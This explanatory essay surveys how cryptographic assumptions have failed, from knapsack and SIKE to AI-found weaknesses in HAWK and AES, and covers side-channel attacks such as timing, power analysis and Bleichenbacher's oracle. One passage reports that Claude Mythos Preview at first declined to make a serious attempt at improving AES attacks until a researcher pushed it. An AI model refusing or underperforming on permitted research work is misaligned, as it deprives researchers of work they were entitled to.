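### How hard is Ring-LWE now?

Aaronson wrote his assessment on the morning of 30 November, before the paper was out. He thought Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and he expected post-quantum cryptography to fall back on generic lattice problems. He saw no imminent danger to encryption in use, but noted that constants "very often are improved". CIRG emphasized the computing resources the attack would need at deployed sizes and advised organizations to continue moving to post-quantum schemes, although it too expects better versions of the attack soon.

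They were mostly answering different questions. Aaronson was asking whether the problem is hard as n grows, while CIRG was asking whether anyone can break the standards. On the first question, the attack is less decisive than his wording suggests. An efficient adversary has only polynomial time, and n^(log n) grows faster than any polynomial. Ring-LWE may therefore still be hard in the textbook sense, but large keys provide much less security than people thought. If an attack took exactly 2^((log₂ n)²) steps, a degree of about 2,500 would give 128 bits of security, and 256 bits would require a degree of 65,536. Against an exponential attack, doubling the degree would be enough to double the bits of security.

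Once the paper was public, Aaronson added an update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. He wrote that the most important new fact was that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on rank. The update narrows his first claim. If n stays at 256 and only the rank grows, as in ML-KEM, the algorithm offers no asymptotic gain over the older attacks. But if somebody removed the dependence on rank, the largest version of ML-KEM would be barely harder to attack than the smallest, because both use n = 256.

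Switching to unstructured lattices, as Aaronson would prefer, avoids this risk but requires larger keys. It would not have helped against Chen's or Simon's algorithm if either had been correct, because both targeted plain LWE, the problem FrodoKEM depends on. Extending them to ML-KEM would have taken further work.

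## Which assumptions have failed, and what is a record of survival worth?

Like lattice problems, several older assumptions owed their credibility to failed attacks, until one succeeded.

| Scheme or problem | Introduced | Broken | Age in years | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle–Hellman knapsack encryption | 1978 | 1982 | 4 | Polynomial time |
| MD5 hash function | 1992 | 2004 | 12 | About an hour on a large server |
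| SHA-1 hash function | 1995 | 2005 on paper, 2017 in practice | 10 and 22 | About 2^63 hash computations |
| Discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic | about 1980 | 2013 | about 33 | Quasi-polynomial time |
| Rainbow signatures | 2005 | 2022 | 17 | 53 hours on a laptop |
| SIKE key exchange | 2011 | 2022 | 11 | About an hour on one processor core |
| RSA and Diffie–Hellman | 1976–77 | 1994, for quantum computers only | 17 | A machine that nobody has built |

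### The knapsack cipher

The knapsack problem is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-hard, but it becomes easy if each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, because the solver can keep taking the largest number that fits in what remains of the total. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built a public-key cipher in 1978 by disguising an easy list as a hard one.

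Suppose the secret list is 1, 3, 5, 11. The receiver multiplies each number by 7, divides by 23, and publishes the remainders 7, 21, 12, 8. To send the bits 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and transmits 27. The receiver undoes the multiplication by 7 by multiplying 27 by 10 and taking the remainder modulo 23, which is 17. The only numbers on the secret list that add up to 17 are 1, 5 and 11, so the message is 1011.

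Adi Shamir showed in 1982 how to remove the disguise. Real keys had about 100 numbers, and the smallest secret ones were around 2^100 times smaller than the modulus m. Let u be the multiplier that the receiver uses for decryption. For each public number b, the product u·b is some multiple k·m plus a secret number a, so

*u/m − k/b = a/(m·b)*.

When a is small, the right-hand side is tiny, so the fractions k/b for the first few public numbers must be nearly equal, even though their denominators look random. Matches this close are rare enough for an algorithm to find them in polynomial time, and they give the approximate value of u/m. The attacker doesn't need the original u and m, because another pair with nearly the same ratio also turns the public list into an easy one.

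Merkle offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a version that disguised the list several times. Ernest Brickell won the prize in 1984 with an attack that undid 40 layers of disguise in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

Robert McEliece published another public-key cipher in 1978, based on the difficulty of correcting errors in a scrambled code. Its original key size lasted until 2008, when Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Christiane Peters described an attack that took about 2^60 operations. The cipher is still secure with larger keys. In 1980, both ciphers had gone two years without being broken, and nothing in those records showed which one would last.

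### MD5 and SHA-1

A cryptographic hash function should make it infeasible to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same digest. For an n-bit digest, a brute-force search can find one by hashing about 2^(n/2) inputs, because the number of pairs to compare grows as the square of the number of inputs. The search takes about 2^64 hashes for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1. Cryptographers assumed that no attack would need far fewer.

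In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for MD5. They took two messages that differ in a few bits and worked out conditions under which the differences cancel as the function mixes its input. Because an attacker chooses both messages, the researchers could set many bits to satisfy the conditions directly and relied on chance only for the rest. With later improvements, an ordinary computer can find a collision in less than a second.

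Specialists had expected MD5 to fail. Two researchers found a weakness in its inner component in 1993, and Hans Dobbertin found collisions in that component in 1996. Many organizations kept using MD5 even after it was broken in 2004. In 2008, Marc Stevens and colleagues used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that could have let them impersonate any secure website.

SHA-1 weakened more gradually. Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack of about 2^69 steps in 2005, which gave users 12 years of warning before Stevens and others produced the first collision in 2017. The 2017 attack took about 2^63 steps, or 6,500 years of work for a single processor core plus 110 years for a single graphics processor.

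### Sudden collapses

The assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute in fields of small characteristic failed with much less warning. The elements of these fields are polynomials with coefficients from a small set, such as 0 and 1. To compute logarithms there, attackers look for polynomials that factor completely into small factors, because each one gives an equation relating the logarithms of its factors. Older methods tried random polynomials and kept the few that factored this way. In 2013, several groups began to use the standard identity that, in a field with q elements, x^q − x is the product of (x − a) over all the elements a. Substituting other expressions for x produces factored polynomials with almost no searching.

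That June, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Antoine Joux and Emmanuel Thomé extended the idea to arbitrary elements. Their algorithm rewrites a polynomial of degree n in terms of polynomials of half the degree, then repeats the process on those. There are about log n rounds, and each multiplies the number of polynomials by a factor polynomial in n, so the total time is n^O(log n).

The attack soon had practical effects. In 2014, Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel re-examined two systems designed for 128 bits of security. They estimated that one had about 59 bits, and they broke the other outright. Diffie and Hellman's key exchange normally works modulo a large prime, where the attack fails because there is no small set of coefficients.

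Rainbow and SIKE both failed in 2022, late in NIST's competition to choose post-quantum standards. Rainbow's public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature is a solution. The signer knows a change of variables that sorts the equations into two layers that are easy to solve one after the other. Ward Beullens found that an attacker can pick a random vector and derive linear equations from it. For about one choice in sixteen, the layers guarantee that some secret vector satisfies those linear equations. The equations eliminate about two thirds of the unknowns, and a laptop can solve what is left. His attack recovered a key for the smallest version of Rainbow in 53 hours on average.

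SIKE used isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Each party takes a secret walk from curve to curve and publishes the endpoint. For the key exchange to work, each also has to publish where the walk sends two agreed points. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those extra points and a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997. Their attack combines two curves into a two-dimensional object that splits apart only if the attacker has guessed the next step of the walk correctly. In the smallest version of SIKE, one party's walk has 137 steps with three options each. The attacker can check the steps roughly one at a time, in a few hundred tests, instead of searching 3^137 complete walks.

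All of these attacks used something that designers had added to make the scheme faster, smaller or workable. A one-layer relative of Rainbow from 1999 has survived, and so has the problem of finding a walk between two curves when nobody publishes extra points. Collapse is most common in young schemes with a lot of structure, but small-characteristic fields were old and well known. One early sign of their weakness came in 1984, when Don Coppersmith found that logarithms in them were easier to compute than those modulo a prime of similar size.

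### A break that waits for a machine

Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm factors numbers and computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time, so a large quantum computer would break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. Since then, whether factoring counts as a hard problem has depended on whether the definition of an efficient adversary includes quantum computers.

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA encryption keep falling. Notebookcheck reports a 2025 estimate from Google Quantum AI that about one million noisy quantum bits could break a 2048-bit RSA key in seven days. The standard earlier estimate, from 2019, was 20 million quantum bits for eight hours. The Quantum Insider's *Google Researcher Lowers Quantum Bar to Crack RSA Encryption* (2025) attributes the reduction to approximate arithmetic, more compact storage and more efficient preparation of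 quantum states. Part of the reduction comes from running the machine for longer, and the total rises slightly, from 160 million to 168 million qubit-hours. But engineers find it much harder to build a larger machine than to run a smaller one for a week. According to Physics World, newer results from Google Quantum AI and the start-up Oratomic could bring the threat to both RSA and elliptic curves closer than many scientists had predicted.

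### Forecasts for factoring

Attacks on RSA with ordinary computers have a long public record, since anyone can publish a large number and challenge others to factor it. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated how quickly factoring would improve.

| Forecast | Size of number | Prediction | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Rivest, 1977 | 129 digits | 40 quadrillion years of computing | 1994 |
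| Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1978 | 200 digits | 3.8 billion years of computing | 2005 |
| Richard Brent, 2000 | 232 digits | 2010 | 2009 |
| Richard Brent, 2000 | 270 digits | 2014 | 2026 |
| Richard Brent, 2000 | 309 digits (1,024 bits) | 2018 | No public factorization |

Rivest's estimate appeared in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column along with a challenge to factor a 129-digit number, slightly larger than the one the estimate was for. About 600 volunteers factored it in eight months. The estimate was probably a slip, because the formula that Rivest and his colleagues used a year later gives only about 20,000 years for a number of this size.

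The 1978 forecast was more careful but still failed badly. The three inventors assumed a computer performing a million operations per second and recommended 200-digit keys. In 2005, a German team factored a 200-digit number in the equivalent of about 75 years on one 2.2 GHz processor, roughly one fifty-millionth of the forecast time. Faster hardware explains a factor of about 2,000. The remaining factor of more than 20,000 came mostly from better algorithms, which the forecast left out.

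Brent fitted a curve to past records, so his forecast assumed algorithms would keep improving at their usual pace. He predicted that someone would factor a D-digit number in the year 13.24·D^(1/3) + 1928.6. The formula was nearly exact for 232 digits, but after that it was too pessimistic about RSA by more than a decade. The main factoring method, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990 and has improved only modestly since.

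Two records fell in September 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, published a factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit number. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* quotes Thomé's estimate that this should cost about three times as much as the previous record, RSA-250, which fell in 2020. Lu gave few details of his method. RSA-896, which has 896 bits or 270 digits, followed 16 days later, as Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. The computation took ten days and about 30 years of processor time, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

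Claude's contribution was to the software, so the number field sieve's running-time formula can still roughly predict how hard larger numbers are to factor. By that formula, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896. It would take about 900 processor-years, or around ten months on Weis's machines. A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times as hard as RSA-896. The security of a given key length erodes slowly, and users can respond by choosing longer keys.

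### How often do new schemes fail?

We can calculate a failure rate from NIST's post-quantum competition because the full list of entrants is public, whereas a list of famous failures leaves out the schemes that survived. In *Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes* (2023), Bernstein counted a submission as broken if its smallest version turned out to be easier to attack than AES, the standard private-key cipher, with a 128-bit key.

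Of the 69 submissions in NIST's first round, which began in late 2017, 33 (48 percent) were broken by 2023. Of the 48 that were still unbroken at the end of that round, 12 (25 percent) were broken later. NIST selected 28 of the original submissions for the second round, and 10 of those (36 percent) were broken.

The first round lasted about a year and eliminated 21 of the 69, or 30 percent. Over roughly the next five years, the survivors failed at a rate of about 6 percent a year. A scheme that had survived the first year of public scrutiny was therefore much less likely to fail in a given year than a new one. Selection by NIST's experts did not indicate greater security, at least by this measure, since the selected schemes failed at a higher rate than the unbroken ones as a whole. NIST may have favoured fast schemes with small keys, which tend to have thinner safety margins.

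Bernstein was not neutral, since he had submitted his own designs and has often criticized NIST. His definition also puts a scheme that lost a few bits of security in the same category as SIKE. But he counted only failures known in 2023, so the true rates can only be higher.

### What years without a break prove

If a scheme has the same unknown chance of failing each year and survives for T years, we can be 95 percent confident that this chance is below about 3/T. The same rule gives a bound of three failures per million after a million test runs without a failure. RSA has survived attacks by ordinary computers for 49 years, which gives a bound of about 6 percent a year. We learn almost nothing about a scheme's yearly chance of failure from four years of survival. A scheme would have to survive for more than three trillion years to bring the bound down to 2^−40 a year.

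The tiny probabilities in security definitions are conditional on the assumption that a problem is hard, and don't come from the historical record. Someone might reasonably be 95 or 99 percent sure of the assumption itself, but no amount of history could justify 99.9999999999 percent.

A constant failure rate is also a poor model. Whether a fast algorithm exists is a fixed mathematical fact, and only its discovery depends on chance. The relevant measure is how much competent effort people have spent looking for it, and calendar years track that badly. During SIKE's 11 years, few people who knew the geometry behind Kani's theorem tried to break the scheme, although the theorem was already 14 years old when SIKE's basic design appeared. Mathematicians have studied factoring for centuries, but before the 1970s they had little practical reason to look for fast methods.

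A record of surviving attacks can discourage the attempts that would make it informative. When a researcher at Anthropic asked its Claude Mythos Preview model to improve the known attacks on AES, the model at first declined to make a serious attempt. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one early run ended with the comment that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence." After blunt encouragement, the model found a better attack on a weakened version of the cipher.

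### HAWK

The same Anthropic report describes the clearest case so far of an AI system finding a weakness that human reviewers had missed. The weakness was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme by a team that includes Léo Ducas of Leiden University. After two years of expert review, HAWK had reached the third round of a second NIST competition, for additional post-quantum signatures. The university gives its own account in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

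HAWK's public key describes a secretly rotated copy of a simple structured lattice, essentially the grid of whole-number points. The signer knows how to rotate it back, but an attacker has to recover the rotation, which is an instance of the lattice isomorphism problem. Earlier researchers had proved that a nontrivial automorphism, a symmetry of the lattice beyond the obvious ones, would let an attacker do this faster. They didn't know whether anyone could find such a symmetry efficiently in HAWK's lattice, and Mythos Preview later found one.

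The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy wrongly rejected the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organizing the work.

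For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack reduced the work of recovering a key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. In *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, Birch (2026) describes this as a change from impractical to a few hours on a single server. The larger versions remain impractical to break because the attack still takes exponential time. But it halves the effective key length, so HAWK would need keys twice as long, which would remove much of its appeal. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, a day after the announcement (The Hacker News, 2026).

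HAWK was a young scheme with a lot of structure, and by Bernstein's figures such schemes often fail without any help from AI. Human reviewers were also still finding problems in it. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted a separate claim in its specification about attackers who register public keys they made themselves. The scheme's reference software hardly checks whether such keys are valid. The AI result was new in its price, since a non-specialist with $100,000 achieved in under a week what two years of public review had not.

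### AES and RSA-1024

The results for older schemes are much smaller. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. At one stage, the earlier attack tried 256 values and looked up each in a large table. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough, though each fingerprint takes longer to compute. The attack still needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody could carry it out, and it doesn't affect the full ten rounds.

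The model improved more on earlier attacks when the cipher was less studied. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and recovers a key within hours on a desktop computer. This pattern fits the idea that scrutiny matters more than age. AES has had 25 years of intense attention as a standard, and the model improved the attack on seven of its rounds by fewer than ten bits.

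In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two results on RSA with 1,024-bit keys, a size that NIST stopped approving for new signatures more than a decade ago. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with human cryptographers found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with fewer resources.

Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that one forgery takes four billion queries, or 46 days at a thousand queries a second. Antipov also reports a 3.5-fold reduction in computation, which lowers security by less than two bits. These results fit the long, gradual weakening of RSA, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

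### The undisclosed weaknesses

More serious news followed on 2 December, when the NSA (the US government's code-breaking agency) and two other agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers on lattices. The companies did not name the affected schemes.

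Outsiders have tried to work out which ones they are. The NSA told operators to look for a list of algorithms that includes the most common elliptic curves, which have 256-bit keys, but not larger curves or RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident. The agency's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the two main curves, was broken. He adds that cryptographers call a scheme broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack it in practice.

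If the inference is right, this failure differs in kind from HAWK's. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, and in some 40 years of scrutiny the best known attack on well-chosen curves had changed little. It would be the oldest and most widely used assumption to weaken so abruptly.

### Stronger attackers and failed attempts

A small calculation shows how better attackers change the value of a good record. Let p be the probability that a scheme has a serious flaw, and d the probability that a search would find the flaw if there is one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a flaw is

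*p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)*.

Of the submissions that survived NIST's first round, 25 percent later failed, so let p be 25 percent. If two years of human review would catch 90 percent of flaws, a scheme that passes has a 3 percent chance of being flawed. If the review would catch only half, the chance is 14 percent. HAWK is a reason to lower the estimate of d, the share of flaws that human review would catch. That raises the estimated risk of every scheme that has passed such a review, even though nobody has found a flaw in it. Schneier applies this to post-quantum schemes in general, which he would expect to be more vulnerable to AI than older schemes because they are newer and less studied.

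The same formula also lowers the estimated risk for schemes that withstand the new attackers. Suppose an AI search that would catch 90 percent of the remaining flaws finds none in the scheme with the 14 percent risk. The risk falls to 1.6 percent, which is lower than it seemed before anyone doubted the human reviewers. Valsorda reasons this way about the lattice standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He takes Anthropic's November results as a sign that the AI companies are attacking both standards and that these results are the best they have found. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, likewise argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger.

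This benefit depends on outsiders learning about the searches that fail. If companies announce only their successes, and outsiders think there is an even chance that a search took place, hearing nothing should lower their estimate of the risk from 14 percent only to about 8 percent. If companies may also keep successes secret, outsiders may have no reason to lower it at all. In October, Birch noted that cryptography was conspicuously absent from the long list of mathematical papers OpenAI had released. A reader could have concluded that the company had not used its models to try to break any ciphers, or that the attempts had failed. The December statement revealed a third possibility, that attempts had succeeded and the company was keeping this secret.

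Reporting is now likely to get worse. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters story in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency is also considering rules that would let it see significant findings first and require security clearances for sensitive work. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so everyone else has to work from hints. It can be reasonable to withhold a working attack until users have replaced the scheme. That reasoning does not apply to a report that a model used a given amount of computation on a named scheme and found nothing, though if companies published such reports for every scheme but one, the omission would reveal which scheme had a working attack.

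Even a full report of a failed search is hard to interpret without an estimate of d. If the researcher had stopped after the early AES runs, they would have counted as failures, though they reflected the model's low expectations more than the cipher's strength. Anthropic and three universities have built CryptanalysisBench, a public collection of ciphers for testing a model's skill at cryptanalysis. Running a model on schemes with known flaws would show how many it can find, provided its training data didn't describe them. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of flaws people have already discovered.

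## How do mathematically sound schemes fail in use?

An attacker who cannot solve the hard problem a scheme relies on may still get the key from the machine that uses it. A security proof covers only what the adversary can send and receive in the security game. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the adversary submits a ciphertext and receives a plaintext or a refusal. A real server also takes time to answer and draws current, both of which can be measured. It may share a processor with other programs, and its key comes from a random number generator that may be flawed. The game leaves out these details, so an attack that exploits them does not contradict the proof.

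### Timing a secret exponent

In RSA decryption and Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a device computes y^x mod n, where x is the secret key and an eavesdropper can see y. Multiplying by y one step at a time would take far too long, so software uses square-and-multiply, which reads the bits of x from left to right. For each bit it squares the running result, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies by y. For x = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the result goes from y to y³, then y⁶, then y¹³. The 0 takes one operation and each 1 after the first takes two, so each bit of the key affects the number of operations.

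The total time therefore shows roughly how many ones the key contains, which still leaves far too many keys to try. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) showed how to get the whole key, using the fact that a multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. Suppose an attacker has recorded the device's total time for many values of y and already knows the first few bits of x. For each y, the attacker can repeat the calculation up to that point and find the exact numbers the device would multiply next if the next bit were 1. This multiplication would be slow for some of the recorded values and fast for others. If the total times tend to be longer for the slow ones, the device did perform the multiplication and the bit is 1. If they don't, the bit is 0. The attacker can then use the same recordings to find the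 next bit.

Kocher measured the effect on a 120 MHz Pentium computer running a common software toolkit. One multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. Yet 250 recordings were enough to tell a right guess from a wrong one in 88.5 percent of trials, slightly more than the 84 percent he had predicted. The attacker can correct the remaining mistakes, because after a wrong guess the predictions stop matching the measured times. The attacker needs only about four times as much computation as the victim and doesn't have to solve the discrete logarithm problem.

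Some obvious repairs do not work. If the device always performs the multiplication and discards the result when the bit is 0, the time taken by the later squarings still depends on the key. Random delays only make the attacker collect more data. In Kocher's example, delays with a standard deviation of one second raise the number of recordings needed from 1,000 to 10 million. He did not consider that an adequate margin, and each user would have to wait several seconds.

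Kocher's preferred defense was blinding. Before an RSA decryption, the device multiplies y by r^e, where r is a fresh random number and e is the public exponent. The exponentiation then gives r·y^x, and the device divides by r. The attacker doesn't know r, so they can't predict any of the multiplications. Kocher noted that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks, because the total time still carries some information about the exponent.

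### Constant-time code and KyberSlash

Most cryptographic software now also relies on constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. Such code must not use a secret to choose the next instruction or the memory address to read, or as an input to an instruction whose duration varies with its inputs. For example, to choose between a and b according to a secret bit s, the program computes a + s·(b − a) instead of branching.

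Kocher had warned that compilers, memory caches and instruction timings would make such code hard to write, and he named division as an instruction whose timing varies. The same fault turned up 28 years later in Kyber, the predecessor of ML-KEM. During decryption, Kyber rounds numbers that depend on the secret key, and its reference code did this by dividing by the modulus q. Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication that always takes the same time. But *SILENT* (2025), a study of statistical tests for timing leaks, explains that on certain platforms the compiler uses a real division when the programmer asks for the smallest possible code. On a Raspberry Pi 2B, a single-board computer, the slow and fast divisions differed by 20 clock cycles, or about 22 billionths of a second.

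Bernstein and nine co-authors published the flaw as KyberSlash in 2024. They recovered complete keys within minutes or hours, depending on which of two divisions they exploited. Maintainers quickly removed the divisions. In the same year, Antoon Purnal found that some versions of the compiler Clang added a branch to another step of Kyber's reference code, which its programmers had deliberately written without one. Kyber's lattice problem was as hard as before, but in both cases the same source code could be safe or unsafe depending on how it was compiled.

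### Leaks from the processor

Checking the compiled program is not enough either. Modern processors predict the result of a slow comparison before it finishes, carry on, and undo the work if the prediction was wrong. In January 2018, Kocher and other researchers published Spectre, an attack that works because the processor doesn't undo everything.

Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside an array before reading from it. The processor may run ahead as if the check had passed, read a secret from beyond the end of the array, and use that secret to decide which other data to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the loaded data remain in the cache, a small fast memory. Another program on the same machine can work out which data were loaded by timing its own reads. The program's instructions never allow the forbidden read, so a careful programmer would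 not find the leak by reading them or by proving them correct. Manufacturers and programmers can add barriers that stop the processor from running ahead, but these slow the machine down, and researchers have kept finding new variants of the attack.

In 2022, Yingchen Wang and colleagues described another such leak, which they called Hertzbleed. Some processors lower their clock speed when they draw a lot of power, and power use depends on the data. Constant-time code performs the same number of steps whatever the secret is, but those steps can take longer when the clock slows. The researchers used this to extract full keys over a network from constant-time implementations of SIKE, about six weeks before Castryck and Decru broke the scheme mathematically.

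### Power analysis and leakage-resilient cryptography

An attacker who holds the device can measure its power consumption. Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published two methods in 1999. In the simpler one, the attacker examines a single recording of the power consumption. If squaring and multiplying produce different shapes in the recording, the attacker can read the key from the order of the shapes.

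The other method, differential power analysis, finds leaks too faint to see in one recording. The attacker records many encryptions and guesses one byte of the key. Using that guess, the attacker predicts one bit inside each calculation, sorts the recordings into two groups by that bit, and compares the groups' averages. If the guess is right, the averages differ at the moment the device handles the bit, while a wrong guess makes the groups nearly random, so the difference mostly cancels. For a 128-bit AES key, this means testing 256 values for each of 16 bytes, or 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128.

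Post-quantum schemes have the same problem. *An Improved Two-Step Attack on Lattice-Based Cryptography* (2024) describes recovering full Kyber keys at all three security levels in about ten minutes from about 15 recordings. It recommends masking and shuffling the order of operations as protections.

Masking splits each secret bit into several random bits, called shares, whose XOR is the secret bit. Suppose a measurement gives the correct value of a bit 55 percent of the time, an edge of 0.1 on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. The attacker needs on the order of 1/0.1², or 100, measurements to be fairly sure of an unprotected bit. With three shares, the edges multiply to 0.001, and the attacker needs on the order of a million measurements. Adding shares increases the user's work polynomially and the attacker's exponentially.

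This calculation assumes that each share leaks separately. In a real circuit, one share may overwrite another in the same register, or signals may arrive at slightly different moments. In either case, the power consumption depends on several shares at once.

Leakage-resilient cryptography tries to prove security against such attacks by adding leakage to the security game. In 2004, Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin proposed assuming that only computation leaks information, so data stays secret while it is not in use. In 2008, Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak constructed a cipher based on this assumption. At every step, their adversary may choose any efficiently computable function of the data in use and learn its output, provided the output is at most λ bits long. The cipher keeps replacing its key, so the adversary cannot combine small leaks from different steps to recover a whole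 key.

The theorem covers even undiscovered side channels, as long as they obey these limits, but the limits are claims about physics. In 2008, Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that memory chips retain their contents for seconds or minutes after losing power, long enough for a thief to read out the keys, so data at rest can leak too. Adi Akavia, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan responded in 2009 with encryption based on learning with errors that tolerates leakage from the entire stored key, but only up to a fixed total amount. Engineers must still find out whether a particular chip stays below that amount. They can measure only the kinds of leak they know how to detect, so their measurements can't put an upper bound on the total.

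### Bleichenbacher's attack and ROBOT

Some servers leak information in their ordinary replies. Before encrypting a message with RSA, software in the 1990s put it into a standard format that began with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by random padding. The receiving server checked the format after decryption, and many servers sent an error message if it was wrong.

Daniel Bleichenbacher showed in 1998 that this error message was enough to decrypt an intercepted ciphertext. Anyone can turn an RSA encryption of m into an encryption of s·m mod n, for any s, without knowing m. If the server accepts the altered ciphertext, then s·m mod n begins with the bytes 0 and 2 and so lies in a narrow range. Each acceptance limits the possible values of m, and after roughly a million queries only one remains, so the attacker recovers m without factoring n.

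The padding format that Bleichenbacher attacked had no security proof. Theorists had already defined the chosen-ciphertext game, but many practitioners thought it gave the attacker unrealistic powers. Bleichenbacher's attack needed only one bit of information per query. The natural replacement was OAEP, which does have a security proof for that game. In 2001, James Manger found that OAEP can still be broken if a server reveals which of its checks failed. About a thousand queries are then enough to decrypt a message encrypted with a 1,024-bit key. The proof doesn't cover this case because the game assumes that every invalid ciphertext gets the same error response.

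The designers of the web protocol TLS kept the old padding and told programmers to hide the error. A server that found bad padding was to continue with a random value, so that the connection would fail later in the same way as any other failed connection. In 2017, Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young tested whether servers did this. Their attack, ROBOT (Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat), worked against 27 of the 100 most visited domains, including Facebook and PayPal. Some servers revealed whether the padding was valid by sending different error codes, and others by closing the connection early or letting it time out. The researchers demonstrated the flaw by signing a message with the private key of Facebook's website. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, no longer uses RSA encryption to exchange keys.

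### Keys that were not random

If the defender's key is not random, a security guarantee means nothing, however hard the underlying problem is.

In 2006, a maintainer of the Linux distribution Debian removed a line from its version of OpenSSL, the most widely used cryptographic library, because a testing tool had warned about uninitialized memory. The line also mixed nearly all the randomness into the library's random number generator. Without it, the generator's output depended mainly on the number that the operating system assigns to each running program, which has at most 32,768 values. For a given key size and type of machine, everyone's new keys therefore came from the same 32,768 possibilities, about 15 bits of security. The keys looked normal, and nobody reported the fault until May 2008.

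Nadia Heninger, Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and Alex Halderman searched the whole internet for such failures in 2012. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. If two devices' keys share one prime, anyone can find it by using Euclid's algorithm to compute the greatest common divisor of the two products. For example, the greatest common divisor of 77 and 91 is 7, and dividing each number by 7 gives the other primes, 11 and 13. The researchers collected millions of public keys and compared them all with one another in a few hours.

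Researchers obtained the private keys of 0.50 percent of hosts using TLS, about 64,000 machines, and of 0.03 percent of hosts using SSH, a protocol for remote logins. Most were routers, firewalls and similar devices that had generated their keys when first switched on, before they had gathered any randomness. Many more hosts, 5.57 percent of those using TLS and 9.60 percent of those using SSH, shared an entire key with another machine in a way that appeared unsafe, often because the manufacturer had installed a default key.

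The researchers computed the private keys of another 1.03 percent of SSH hosts from signatures. A DSA signature satisfies s·k = H(m) + x·r modulo a public number q, where x is the private key and k is a random number that the signer must never use twice. The values s, r and the message hash H(m) are public, so two signatures with the same k give two linear equations in the two unknowns k and x. The signer therefore needs good randomness for every signature, even if the key was generated well.

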